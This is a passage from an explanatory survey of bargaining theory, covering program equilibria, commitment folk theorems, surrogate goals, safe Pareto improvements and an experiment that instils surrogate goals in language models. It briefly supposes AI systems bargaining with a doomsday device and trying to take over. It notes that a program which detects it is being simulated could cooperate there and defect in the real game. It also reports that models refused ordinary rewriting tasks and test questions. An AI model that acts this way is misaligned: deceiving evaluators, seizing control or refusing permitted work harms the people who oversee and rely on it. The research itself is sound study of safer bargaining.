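2. Left alone, the other would make its best reply. The leader pays it just enough to choose the reply with the largest total payoff instead. What the leader has left is the surplus it can extract, and it chooses its action to make this as large as possible.
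3. The follower guarantees the leader that amount in return for switching to the best joint outcome overall, and keeps whatever remains.
4. The players repeat the calculation with the roles reversed, and each receives the average of its two results.

If *M* is the largest possible total, and *S*₁ and *S*₂ are the surpluses that players 1 and 2 can extract when they lead, player 1 receives

*M*/2 + (*S*₁ − *S*₂)/2.

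This resembles the formula for the variable-threat solution, with extractable surplus in place of threat payoffs. Harming the other player lowers what that player would accept, but it lowers the total by the same amount, so it doesn't increase the surplus the threatener can extract.

In the factory example, *M* is 9. If the neighbour leads, she must leave the owner the 4 he could earn from the noisy machine, so she can extract 5. If he leads, he can extract 4. The formula gives him 4.5 + (4 − 5)/2, or 4, and gives her 5. The option of dumping waste changes none of these numbers:

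| | Variable threats: owner, neighbour | ROSE value: owner, neighbour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Owner cannot dump waste | 6.5, 2.5 | 4, 5 |
| Owner can dump waste | 14.5, -5.5 | 4, 5 |

Diffractor showed that five conditions suffice to single out this answer when one player can act and the other can only pay. One condition is that the result must not change when actions that destroy the other player's payoff are added. The argument for the ROSE value is less complete for games in which both players can act.

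The neighbour gets the whole gain from the quiet machine here, which may seem unfair to the owner. Similarly, if a baker has already baked a loaf and can only give it to a customer or throw it away, the ROSE value gives the baker almost nothing for it. To get more, the baker would have to agree on a price before buying the flour.

A more serious limit is that the ROSE value still rewards conditional threats. A button that destroys the target's payoff does not help the threatener, but a threat to destroy it only if the target refuses can still help. In the warehouse example, the best total is 0, with no threat. If the extortionist leads with a binding threat, the owner's best reply gives her -6 and the total is -2, so he can extract 4. If she leads with a policy of refusing, he stays away and she can extract 0. The ROSE value treats the right to move first as a coin toss, so it gives him (4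 − 0)/2, or 2, and gives her -2.

That is still better for the owner than the variable-threat solution, which gives him 4 and her -4. Increasing the fire damage from 10 to 20 would raise his variable-threat payoff to 5 but leave his ROSE value at 2. So under the ROSE value, the threatener's gain from a conditional threat depends on what he can get the target to concede, and threatening worse harm doesn't increase it. But the owner would do better still if she could make it known that she refuses at least two-thirds of the time, because she would then pay nothing.

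The idea extends to problems where the players can't pay each other, though there may then be several ROSE points. In the earlier clash of standards, it gives (8, 3), halfway between player 1's best outcome, (10, 0), and (6, 6), which is the best outcome player 2 could choose if it also wanted to be kind to player 1. Lowering player 2's disagreement payoff doesn't move this point:

| Standard | Disagreement at (0, 0) | Disagreement at (0, -5) |
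| --- | --- | --- |
| Nash | 6, 6 | 6.67, 5 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 7.14, 4.29 | 7.69, 3.46 |
| ROSE | 8, 3 | 8, 3 |

Player 2 does worst under the ROSE standard in both columns, even though the standard is meant to protect players from threats. A player 2 who considers (6, 6) fair could treat a demand for (8, 3) like any other unequal offer and accept it just under 75% of the time.

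## The case for commitments that depend on the other side's commitments

A bargainer can also commit to one thing if the other side has made a suitable commitment and to something else if it hasn't. Two selfish players can use such commitments to cooperate in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, which they can't do with unconditional ones. Suppose the payoffs are these, with player 1's first:

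| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Player 1 cooperates | -1, -1 | -3, 0 |
| Player 1 defects | 0, -3 | -2, -2 |

Each player gains 1 by defecting, whatever the other does. If player 1 visibly binds herself to cooperate, player 2 gets 0 by defecting and -1 by cooperating, so he defects and she gets -3. If she binds herself to defect, he defects too. A promise to copy his action would get him to cooperate if she could act after him, but here they act at the same time.

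### Programs that read each other

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, got round this by having each player submit a computer program to act for it. A program is both a set of instructions and a text that another program can read. Tennenholtz's program compares the other player's program with its own text, then cooperates if the two are identical and defects if they aren't.

When both players submit this program, each gets -1. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects, and the player who switched gets -2 at best. Neither can gain by switching, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium even though the players meet only once.

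This is a program game, in which each player submits a program that can read the other's program before choosing an action. The players submit their programs at the same time, and every program must eventually return an action. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs. *Program equilibrium* (van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, 2013) traces the idea to a 1988 article by Howard.

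The players may still fail to cooperate. Two programs that always defect are also an equilibrium, because nobody can do better than defect against a program that always defects.

Conditional commitments can also work without computers. In *A commitment folk theorem*, Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010) imagine a divorcing couple whose dispute is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each spouse can hire a tough lawyer, who is always aggressive, or a flexible one, who cooperates only with another flexible lawyer. The lawyers know each other's type. Hiring a flexible lawyer is never worse than the alternatives, and if both spouses do so, they settle amicably.

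### The commitment folk theorem

Extending this to other games requires a suitable punishment for anyone who submits the wrong program. A player's minimax payoff is the lowest payoff the other side can hold it to when the player makes its best reply to the punishment. This is -2 in the Prisoner's Dilemma above. In the earlier game of Chicken it is 2, because a player facing certain aggression can still yield.

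Tennenholtz proved that a program equilibrium can produce any outcome that gives each player at least its minimax payoff, provided the players could produce that outcome by choosing their own strategies, including randomised ones. In the proof, everyone submits the same program, which lists each player's part in the agreed outcome and a punishment for each player. If all the programs match, each plays its part. If one player's program differs, the others limit that player to its minimax payoff, so the player gains nothing by deviating.

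Game theorists call results like this "folk theorems". The best-known ones concern repeated games, in which players can punish a deviation in later rounds. Kalai and colleagues proved a more complete version for conditional commitments in two-player games, which also covers outcomes that require the players to randomise together. One of their examples is a game in which each player fights or relinquishes:

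| | Player 2 fights | Player 2 relinquishes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Player 1 fights | 2, 2 | 10, 0 |
| Player 1 relinquishes | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |

If the players randomise separately, the highest equal payoff they can get is 3.125 each, but each expects 5 if a single coin toss decides who relinquishes. They can produce this toss by each submitting "heads" or "tails" with their commitment. One player fights if their choices match, and the other fights if they don't. As long as one of them picks at random, the other can't influence the odds.

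Randomised punishments are harder to arrange. A punishment may work only if its victim can't predict it, but the victim's device may be able to read which action the punisher's device will take. One solution Kalai and colleagues mention is to punish any device that bases its own action on this information.

Conditional commitments can also contradict each other. Suppose two shops advertise a price of $500 and each promises to undercut any competitor's price by $50. No pair of prices satisfies both promises. Kalai and colleagues avoid this by making each commitment depend on the text of the other commitment rather than on the resulting action, and by allowing only commitments that give a definite action against every possible rival commitment. They also let each player decline to commit and play the original game.

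The theorem allows equilibria that are bad for a target as well as good ones. In Chicken, any division of 8 that gives each player at least 2 can be an equilibrium outcome. If both players submit "yield if your program is the same as mine, and otherwise be aggressive", they get 4 each, but other programs would give one of them 6 and the other 2. In the threat game, the warehouse owner's minimax payoff is -6, because the extortionist can make a binding threat whatever she does. So in equilibrium, he may leave her alone or she may pay him.

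### Cooperating without identical programs

Tennenholtz's programs compare their texts, so one extra space in either program would turn cooperation into defection. In Chicken, the same difference would cause a crash. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer call these equilibria "very brittle" and instead study programs that run each other. Such programs respond the same way to any two opponents that behave the same way.

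Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed a simple program of this kind for the Prisoner's Dilemma. With a small probability, say 1%, it cooperates whatever the opponent's program is. Otherwise it simulates the opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's simulated move. Oesterheld likens this to tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round of a repeated game and then copies the other player's last move.

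When two such programs meet, each simulates the other, which simulates the first, and so on. At each level there is a 1% chance that the program cooperates without simulating further, so the chain ends after about 100 levels on average. Each level then copies the one below it, so both programs cooperate. If one program always defects, the other cooperates only 1% of the time, so the defector's owner gets -1.98 on average instead of the -1 from mutual cooperation.

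### Private information

Bargainers may also fail to agree because one of them knows something it can't safely reveal. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) uses the example of two countries close to war over territory. Country 1 offers a split, and if country 2 rejects it, they fight. Country 1 doesn't know whether country 2's army is strong or weak.

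Suppose the territory is worth 10 and each side loses 1 by fighting, whoever wins. A strong country 2 wins 80% of the time, so it expects 7 from a war. A weak one wins 40% of the time and expects 3. Country 1 can offer 7, which either type would accept, and keep 3. If it offers 3 instead, it keeps 7 when country 2 is weak, but a strong country 2 fights and country 1 expects 1. If country 1 thinks there is a 30% chance that country 2 is strong, the low offer gives it 5.2 on average. It therefore makes the low offer, and war follows whenever country 2 is strong.

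A strong country 2 could announce its strength, but a weak one would make the same announcement. The strong one could instead prove its strength by letting in inspectors. In many models, being able to prove such facts is enough to avoid conflict, because players with good news reveal it and everyone assumes the worst about those who don't.

In this example, though, the inspectors would also learn which of two sites is country 2's weak point. Attacking the right site raises country 1's payoff by 1 and lowers country 2's by 3, while attacking the wrong one lowers country 1's by 2. Country 1 won't attack on a guess, but it will after an inspection. It would then offer a strong country 2 the 7 it could expect from a war and attack the weak point as well, leaving country 2 with 4, so a strong country 2 does better to refuse inspection and fight.

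DiGiovanni and Clifton let each player make its disclosures, as well as its actions, depend on the other's commitment. Country 2 could admit inspectors only if country 1 has committed to leave the weak point alone, to offer 8 if the army is strong, and to offer 3 if it is weak. Both sides then avoid the war:

| | Without conditional disclosure | With conditional disclosure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Country 1, on average | 5.2 | 5.5 |
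| Country 2 if strong | 7 | 8 |
| Country 2 if weak | 3 | 3 |

If country 1 makes any other commitment, country 2 keeps its secrets and rejects every offer, which leaves country 1 with 3.8 on average. Country 2 has to keep its secrets while it punishes, because country 1 could use them to escape some of the punishment.

In general, DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that the equilibrium outcomes are the feasible ones in which each player, given its private facts, expects at least as much as it would get if the others punished it. In Forges's *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (2013), players can make conditional commitments but can't prove their private facts. Equilibrium outcomes must then also be incentive compatible, meaning no player would gain by lying about its private facts. The deal in the table fails this test because a weak country 2 would claim to be strong and collect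 8.

If each side discloses only when the other does, they could wait for each other forever. DiGiovanni and Clifton's simplest solution is for each device to check whether the other is the right one, as Tennenholtz's program does. They also built a version that simulates the other programs and occasionally discloses and cooperates unconditionally. This makes it slightly exploitable. If the chance of unconditional cooperation is 1% at each level of simulation, a deviator can gain at most about 2% of the largest payoff in the game. The programs also mustn't be able to detect which level they are at, because a program that could detect it was in a simulation could cooperate there and defect in the real game.

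The theorem assumes that the players start with the same beliefs about what the private facts might be, that nobody can fake a disclosure, and that everyone can see a trustworthy random signal. Each player must also be able to check that the program it reads is the one that will act. But the program's code may contain the facts its owner wants to withhold. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggested that AI agents could put copies of themselves in a secure box, where the copies would read each other's code and report only what the agents' commitments allow. They said that neither human institutions nor AI systems of the time had the necessary transparency and power to commit.

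Existing commitment devices have further weaknesses. Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023) point out in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* that whoever decides the order of transactions on a blockchain can simulate other people's commitments and insert a profitable one of their own just before them.

### Agents that learn to make agreements

Agents may be able to make conditional commitments without showing each other their code. Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, tested a mechanism with three stages:

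1. Each agent proposes an action for itself.
2. Each agent sees all the proposals and decides whether to commit to the joint plan.
3. If everyone commits, the environment makes them all carry out their proposals. If anyone declines, each agent chooses its action freely.

An agent can therefore commit to cooperating without the risk that the others will defect. The agents were neural networks that learned by trial and error to increase their own rewards. Zhu and colleagues' learning method also accounted for how an agent's proposals affect the others' willingness to commit, using either the others' actual policies or estimates of them. One version penalised agents in training for proposing plans that would leave any agent worse off than it would be with no agreement.

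Zhu and colleagues compared this method with three others. In one, the agents learned independently. In another, a mediator recommended actions and was trained to maximise the total reward. In the third, agents could agree to pay each other.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the payoffs given above, the new method led to mutual cooperation and a total reward of -2. Independent learners and agents that could pay each other soon settled on mutual defection, for a total of -4. One version of the mediator came second, and another didn't settle on either outcome.

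The new method also did best in two longer games, each lasting 16 steps. In one, two agents started at opposite ends of a row of four cells. An agent earned a reward by moving towards the other's end, but the other lost twice as much. Only agents using the new method learned to keep away from each other. In the other game, an agent could gain 2 only if its partner lost 1, so no agreement about a single step could help both. Zhu and colleagues had to let agents commit to several steps at once, and the agents then learned to take turns, which earned each an average of 0.5 per step.

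They also tested the method on a public goods game, in which agents can contribute to a pool that grows by half. The last column below assumes that each agent can contribute 1 and that the agents share the pool equally.

| Agents | Joint plans that everyone accepted | Total reward | Total if everyone contributed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 99.6% | 0.997 | 1 |
| 3 | 99.4% | 1.491 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 99.6% | 1.989 | 2.5 |
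| 10 | 99.1% | 3.659 | 5 |

The agents still almost always agreed as the groups grew, but the larger groups fell well short of the best possible total. The five-agent result is about what four contributors would produce, with each of them gaining 0.2 and the fifth agent contributing nothing and gaining 1.2. If only three contributed, each would lose 0.1 and do better to reject the plan. With ten agents, at least seven must contribute for the contributors to gain, and the reported total corresponds to about 7.3 contributors. The agents therefore seem to have learned to accept nearly every plan while letting about as many agents free-ride as the contributors would tolerate.

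These agents had also trained together, for up to 10,000 rounds in the two-player games. Unlike bargainers meeting for the first time, they had plenty of time to learn how their partners responded to proposals.

### Choosing a program without knowing the other's

Programs in a program game can read each other, but the players have to choose their programs first. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, show how this can go wrong. In their Scheduling Game, two people have AI assistants arrange a meeting for them, and they meet only if the assistants pick the same time slot:

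| | Player 2 picks slot 1 | Player 2 picks slot 2 | Player 2 picks slot 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Player 1 picks slot 1 | 3, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1 picks slot 2 | 0, 0 | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1 picks slot 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Player 1 has to guess what program player 2 will submit. Player 2 prefers slot 2, so it would be sensible for player 2 to submit a program that picks slot 2 unless player 1's program is exactly "always slot 1". In that case it picks slot 1, because player 1's program will pick slot 1 whatever player 2 does.

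If player 1 expects this flexible program, her best choice is "always slot 1", which gets her 3. No other program can get her more than 1. But if player 2 has submitted "always slot 2", player 1 gets nothing by insisting on slot 1. Suppose she expects only these two programs and gives the flexible one probability *q*. Insisting on slot 1 then gets her 3*q* on average, while always picking slot 2 gets her 1 for certain, so she insists whenever *q* is above one-third.

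Player 2 can reason in the same way about her. If each thinks there is an even chance that the other is flexible, each expects 1.5 from insisting, so both insist:

| | Player 2: always slot 2 | Player 2: flexible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Player 1: always slot 1 | 0, 0 | 3, 1 |
| Player 1: flexible | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |

The two sides get nothing, although either side's program could have read the other's and given way. Two flexible programs would also fail to agree, because each gives way only to a program that never gives way.

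DiGiovanni and colleagues describe the clash as a subjective equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is best given that player's beliefs about the others, though those beliefs may be wrong. Formally, if player *i* believes that the other player's program *p*ⱼ follows the probability distribution *β*ᵢ, then *i*'s program must maximise *i*'s expected payoff under *β*ᵢ. The two insistent programs are not a Nash equilibrium, because either player would switch if it knew the other's program.

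The folk theorems are about Nash equilibria, so they show that players can keep to an agreement once they expect it, but not how they come to expect the same one. Suppose player 1 submits "slot 1 if your program is the same as mine, and otherwise punish", while player 2 submits the equivalent program for slot 2. The programs differ, so each punishes the other, even though both players wanted an agreement.

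Subjective equilibrium arguably explains too much, since almost any failure qualifies given the right mistaken beliefs. DiGiovanni and colleagues accept that it is a weak concept, but they use it because they want to find programs that players would prefer under a wide range of beliefs, such as ones that renegotiate after a clash. The beliefs in the Scheduling Game are fairly reasonable, since the flexible program is a good choice against a stubborn opponent.

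Negotiating first may not prevent the clash either. DiGiovanni and colleagues cite work by the economist Matthew Rabin on players who can negotiate before they act. If the players end up knowing each other's strategies, each is guaranteed at least its lowest payoff among the efficient outcomes, which is 1 in the Scheduling Game. They lose that guarantee if they may still be mistaken about each other's strategies.

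The warehouse owner can gain from a program game, because the extortionist's program can read her policy of refusing before it makes a threat. But the extortionist has to choose his program before he knows hers. She might have submitted one that pays only if his program makes the threat unconditionally. If he thinks the chance of this is above one-third, and that she otherwise always refuses, he does best to submit an unconditional threat. If she has actually submitted "always refuse", he gets -2 and she gets -10.

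## The case for making carried-out threats less harmful

An owner who always refuses to pay can still lose her warehouse, because an extortionist may wrongly expect her to pay. Partial refusal, staying uninformed and conditional commitments leave the same risk. Some theorists therefore accept that bargainers will sometimes carry out their threats, and look for ways to make this less harmful. They try to keep each side's bargaining power the same, because a threatener who would lose from the change has no reason to accept it.

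### Surrogate goals

Suppose Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves a local market. If he refuses and she follows through, he loses customers. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to explain surrogate goals, which are added to an agent to draw threats towards something whose loss does no real harm to its principal, the person it bargains for. Bob hands his decisions to an AI agent and tells it to care as much about Alice burning $100 of her own money as about her spending $100 on hostile advertising. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead. This threat is as likely to drive Bob out of the market and costs her the same if he refuses, but Bob loses nothing if she carries it out.

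Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea of surrogate goals in unpublished work in 2016, while working at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with worst-case risks from advanced AI. Tobias Baumann coined the name in a 2017 blog post, and Eliezer Yudkowsky independently considered something similar. The Center gives this history in *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*.

The payoffs in the threat game show what the owner could gain. Suppose she appoints an agent that refuses half of all arson threats. She also gives it the goal of preventing the extortionist from burning 2 units of his own money, the same amount that arson would cost him.

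| What the extortionist threatens | He expects | The owner expects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| To burn the warehouse | 1 | -8 |
| To burn his own money | 1 | -3 |

She still pays half the time, but she no longer loses the building the other half.

The agent has to respond to threats to burn money in the same way as it responds to threats of arson. If it refused 60% of threats to burn money, the extortionist would expect only 0.4 from making one, so he would threaten arson instead. If it refused only 40% of them, he would expect 1.6 and she would expect -3.6. Caring too much about the surrogate can also attract threats that nobody would otherwise have made. An agent that refuses 70% of arson threats deters them, but if it refused only 60% of threats to burn money, those would be worth making.

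The owner has an incentive to undermine this, because once the extortionist is only threatening to burn his own money, she would like her agent to refuse every time. The extortionist therefore needs some assurance that the agent really has the goal and that the owner can't override it.

Even if the threatener trusts the agent completely, he might still choose arson, because an agent that cares equally about both threats leaves him indifferent between them. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, the Center's April 2026 plan of work, DiGiovanni suggests making the surrogate threat slightly more attractive. He calls a policy "*α*-concession-equivalent" if the target is as likely to concede to a surrogate threat as to an equally credible ordinary threat that would cost the threatener *α* times as much to carry out. When *α* is just above 1, the threatener prefers the surrogate.

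A larger *α* can compensate an extortionist who doubts that the agent will respond to surrogate threats. Suppose he thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent secretly ignores them. He then expects the agent to refuse 55% of the time, so threatening to burn 2 gives him 0.7 on average, compared with 1 for threatening arson. The agent can make up the difference by treating a threat to burn 1.45 like a threat of arson that costs him 2 to carry out, which makes *α* about 1.4. But if he thinks the chance is above 50%, he would prefer to threaten arson even if the surrogate threat cost him nothing to carry out.

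Compensating the extortionist this way makes threats harder to deter. If he loses 1.45 by carrying out a threat, the threat is worth making unless the agent refuses more than 73% of the time. If he later comes to trust the agent, a refusal rate of 70% will no longer deter him.

Some threateners may ignore the surrogate goal because they haven't noticed it or don't understand it. If the agent responds to arson threats as it did before, the owner is no worse off against these threateners than if she had never adopted the goal. She could encourage extortionists to target the surrogate by having her agent refuse 60% of arson threats instead of 50%. But an extortionist who threatened arson anyway would then burn the building more often, and her expected payoff would fall from -8 to -8.4. Oesterheld and colleagues chose to study agents that respond to both threats alike, partly for this reason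 and partly because they thought this behaviour was harder to produce.

They see two advantages of surrogate goals over other protections. Alice has no reason to resist a surrogate goal, because it doesn't harm her as a commitment never to give in would. Bob also doesn't have to work out how strong her position is, as he would if he offered her a fixed sum to leave him alone.

### An experiment with language models

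Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether they could give language models this surrogate goal. They used GPT-4 to draft 101 scenarios, then filtered and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumours about a restaurant owner unless he buys a listing in its directory. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. Each scenario also has a version with a threat to do something pointless, such as spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas. The model decides whether to give in, and the researchers sampled 20 answers for each scenario.

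Some models tended never to give in to threats, which would have made the surrogate goal trivial to implement. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as much as to real ones. The researchers therefore told the models to ignore pointless threats and give in to highly effective ones, so the experiment doesn't show how often models give in without such instructions.

They compared these methods:

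- **Prompting.** The prompt explains surrogate goals and tells the model to adopt one.
- **Three-step scaffolding.** The model first decides whether the text contains a surrogate threat. If it does, the model rewrites it as an ordinary threat. It then responds to the rewritten text in a fresh context. Since that context doesn't mention surrogate goals, the model can't refuse on the grounds that the threat is harmless. One variant used a model that the researchers had trained to do the rewriting.
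- **Fine-tuning.** Further training teaches the model to answer a surrogate threat as it would have answered the ordinary one. The researchers trained on 69 scenarios and tested on the other 32.

They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 in April 2024, two years before the paper came out. The other models they name, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, were also old by then, so the results are a better guide to the methods than to current models.

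The main measure is the squared difference between the probability of giving in to a surrogate threat after the intervention and the probability of giving in to the ordinary threat before it, averaged over scenarios. With only 20 samples, chance makes this figure too large. For example, if a model had a 50% chance of giving in to each threat, the squared difference between the rates in two sets of 20 answers would still average 0.025. The researchers subtracted an estimate of this sampling error, so some of their figures are negative even though a true squared difference can't be. A true squared difference of 0.001 would correspond to a change of about 3 percentage points.

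Fine-tuning came closest to the intended behaviour, followed closely by three-step scaffolding, and prompting did much worse. The ranking was the same across models, though GPT-3.5 refused to rewrite threats so often that the three-step method gave answers for only 55 of 101 scenarios. For ordinary threats, fine-tuning and the three-step method produced negative error estimates, so the researchers detected no change in behaviour, but the simple prompt changed responses considerably.

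A model with this surrogate goal might also start preventing people from burning money when nobody is threatening anyone, for example by campaigning against an art installation that burns banknotes. The researchers checked this with 1,216 further scenarios. The approximate changes in the models' behaviour were:

| Method | Change from the model's usual behaviour |
| --- | --- |
| Three-step scaffolding | at most 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model |
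| Prompting, with written reasoning | slightly over 5 points |
| Fine-tuning | about 9 points |
| Prompting, without written reasoning | over 10 points |

Fine-tuning was best at reproducing responses to threats but had larger side effects than scaffolding. The three-step method helps limit side effects because the model answers the original text as usual if it finds no surrogate threat. Both methods had at most a very small effect on standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding. With the simple prompt, Claude 3 Opus, but not GPT-4, did much worse on these tests, apparently because it refused more questions. Oesterheld and colleagues favour the three-step method overall.

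The scenarios allow only two responses, giving in or refusing. A real business might answer hostile advertisements by running positive ones, and it isn't clear what the equivalent response to a threat to burn money would be. A threat against one party can also involve a third party, whom burning money would not affect. The experiment tested only targets, so it provides no evidence that threateners would believe that a target has a surrogate goal or switch to threatening that goal. The researchers suggest measuring how much other agents can extract with each kind of threat.

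### Safe Pareto improvements

Surrogate goals are an example of a safe Pareto improvement, a change to how all parties bargain that leaves none worse off, and can leave some better off, whatever their original strategies were. Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced the concept in 2022 for people who hand a game over to representatives and can't assign probabilities to how the representatives will play. These people look for changes to the representatives' options or goals that help everyone however the representatives play.

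DiGiovanni and colleagues use a more general definition. Let *p* be the players' strategies and *f*(*p*) the strategies after the change. Then *f* is a safe Pareto improvement if:

- for every *p*, each player gets at least as much under *f*(*p*) as under *p*; and
- for at least one *p*, some player gets more.

In their example, two parties who would otherwise go to war over territory could instead hold a lottery in which each side's chance of getting the territory equals its chance of winning the war. In the earlier example of two countries close to war, when country 2 is strong, fighting gives it an average of 7 and country 1 an average of 1. The lottery would raise these averages to 8 and 2. The parties would have to agree on the odds, but not on a fair division. DiGiovanni suggests that they could simulate a war and honour the result, and mentions single combat as a historical precedent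 with important differences.

### Programs that renegotiate

In the Scheduling Game, two programs that each insist on their owner's favourite slot get nothing. DiGiovanni and colleagues propose programs that can recover from such a clash. Each contains a default program, which is whatever its owner would otherwise have submitted, and works as follows:

1. It checks whether the other program can also renegotiate. If not, it follows its default.
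2. If so, it works out what the two defaults would do against each other.
3. If the result is inefficient, meaning that another outcome would be better for someone and worse for nobody, it picks an improvement it would accept.
4. If both programs pick the same improvement, they carry it out. Otherwise they do what their defaults would have done.

If both programs replace a clash with slot 3, each player gets 1.

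Two sides can renegotiate without softening their demands. DiGiovanni imagines two AI systems negotiating over the values of a powerful successor. One demands a 50% share for its own values, while the other demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if refused. Each could add a clause committing it to try to take over without doomsday devices if their demands clash and the other has the same clause. They would still make the same demands and still fight, but the fight would be less destructive.

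A player may worry that others will treat her worse if her program can renegotiate. DiGiovanni and colleagues rule this out by assuming each player is certain that, when the programs don't renegotiate, the other program will respond to hers exactly as it would have responded to her default program. Adding the ability to renegotiate then can't lower her expected payoff, because she gets what her default would have got her if renegotiation fails and at least as much if it succeeds. They also assume that players choose to renegotiate when it makes no difference to their expected payoff.

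### A floor under both payoffs

The players may still disagree about which improvement to make. After a clash in the Scheduling Game, player 1 could insist on replacing it with slot 1, while player 2 insists on slot 2. Their programs wouldn't match, and both players would get nothing again. Oesterheld and Conitzer called this the selection problem.

DiGiovanni and colleagues partly solve this problem by letting each program announce a set of acceptable outcomes instead of one. The outcomes that appear in both sets form the agreement set. If the agreement set isn't empty, a selection rule picks an outcome from it that no other outcome in the set improves on. The players have to use the same rule, but DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that the players have no reason to fight over which one, because they could reach the same results under a different rule by announcing different sets.

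Each program's announcement can depend on the other program's rule for choosing its set. Suppose player 1 would accept (1.5, 0.5), which the players could produce by tossing a coin between slot 1 and no meeting, and is considering also offering (1, 1). The extra offer gains her 1 against a player 2 who would reject everything else. But if player 2 accepts both outcomes, the selection rule might pick (1, 1), giving her 1 instead of 1.5. She can avoid this by offering (1, 1) only to programs with which she would otherwise get less than 1.

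With such programs, each player can secure at least the lowest payoff it receives in any efficient outcome. DiGiovanni and colleagues call the pair of these lowest payoffs the "Pareto meet minimum". In the Scheduling Game, this payoff is 1 for each player, which is what it would get by agreeing to the other's favourite slot.

After a clash, player 1 adds to her set every outcome that gives player 2 exactly 1 and herself between 1 and 3. Player 2 adds every outcome that gives player 1 exactly 1 and himself between 1 and 3. The only outcome they both add is (1, 1), so even if they agree on nothing else, they meet in slot 3.

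If player 1 offered player 2 more than his floor, he would have a reason to drop the outcomes she likes best from his own set. He has no such reason if she offers him only what he would get from her complete surrender. Yudkowsky's rule for bargaining with people who have different ideas of fairness follows a similar logic.

Outcomes at the floor can be wasteful. In the earlier game of Chicken, each player's floor is 2, the payoff from yielding to an aggressor. Two aggressive players would therefore get 2 each instead of -10, although they could have had 4 each by both yielding. They could produce (2, 2) with a lottery in which both yield six times in seven and crash one time in seven. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that there are always some beliefs under which players get no more than their floors, even if their programs can renegotiate repeatedly.

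The guarantee depends on further assumptions about punishment. A program that never renegotiates must treat a program that announces sets as it would treat that program's default. Each player must also be certain that if it adds these floor offers, the other side's only possible response will be to accept some of them, without withdrawing any offers of its own. DiGiovanni and colleagues find this plausible because the added offers give the other side no incentive to become tougher.

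### Higher demands once conflict is cheap

A safe Pareto improvement leaves everyone at least as well off for any fixed set of original strategies. But a bargainer who expects conflict to do little harm may choose a more aggressive original strategy, much as an insured driver may take more risks.

In the threat game, the extortionist's floor is 0, from making no threat, and the owner's is -6, from conceding to one. Suppose both programs fall back on these floors whenever she refuses a binding threat. He then loses nothing when she refuses, so his expected payoff from threatening her is 4(1 − *q*), where *q* is her refusal rate. The refusal rate at which he breaks even rises from two-thirds to 100%. An owner who used to deter him by refusing 70% of the time would now receive a threat and end up with -6 whether she conceded or refused. A surrogate goal that leaves his costs unchanged avoids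 this particular problem, because he still loses 2 when he burns his own money.

DiGiovanni considers two conditions that a bargainer might impose before agreeing to take part:

- **Participation independence:** the other side makes the same demands as it would have made if she hadn't taken part.
- **Foreknowledge independence:** the other side makes the same demands as it would have made if it had known in advance that she wouldn't take part.

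An agent can meet participation independence without meeting foreknowledge independence. For example, it might demand 60% whether or not the other side takes part, but only because it expected the other side to take part. If it had known the other side wouldn't, it would have demanded 50%. The same is true of the extortionist if he submits a program that threatens the owner because he expects her program to renegotiate. He chooses his program without seeing hers, so her actual choice doesn't affect it, but his expectation does. DiGiovanni says it is still unclear whether foreknowledge independence is necessary.

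Some of the other assumptions may also fail. DiGiovanni defends the assumption about punishment by arguing that an agent could offer a fallback only to agents that don't bargain harder against those who make such offers. An agent that bargained harder would then lose the fallback. But the other agent might base its demands on a crude fact, such as whether its opponent uses safe Pareto improvements at all, because it fears that responding to detailed information would let others exploit it. DiGiovanni also acknowledges that the published program makes its fallback offer unconditionally, so others have little to lose by renegotiating more aggressively against it. He thinks this is easy to fix but hasn't yet confirmed it.

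Each program must also be able to verify how the other would have responded to different programs. Otherwise, an agent can't tell whether its willingness to accept an improvement has made its opponent greedier. DiGiovanni suggests that a surrogate goal might be easier to verify, because the opponent would only have to check that the agent's goals had changed and that the agent had full control of the negotiation. Another obstacle, according to a post listed in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research*, is that an agent might opt out to signal that it is aggressive.

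### Better than which alternative?

Oesterheld has pointed out a gap in the case for surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements. Showing that an arrangement is better for everyone than the default doesn't show that each party should choose it over its other options. The warehouse owner expects -3 with a surrogate goal, compared with -8 with an agent that refuses half of all arson threats. But if she can make it known that her agent always refuses, the extortionist leaves her alone and she gets 0. She might reasonably prefer that to the surrogate goal, although the extortionist wouldn't.

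One response is for the owner to adopt the surrogate goal first and only then decide how often her agent should refuse. If she wants it to always refuse, it can refuse surrogate threats too. An extortionist who misjudges her then burns his own money and leaves the warehouse standing.

Renegotiation programs are another response, because they can take any strategy as their default. An owner who thinks "always refuse" is her best program can keep it and add renegotiation in case of a clash. DiGiovanni says the gap closes if a change improves on every strategy the parties might have used, not just a special default. But the parties might have chosen different strategies if they hadn't expected to renegotiate.

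### Early commitments that rule out improvements

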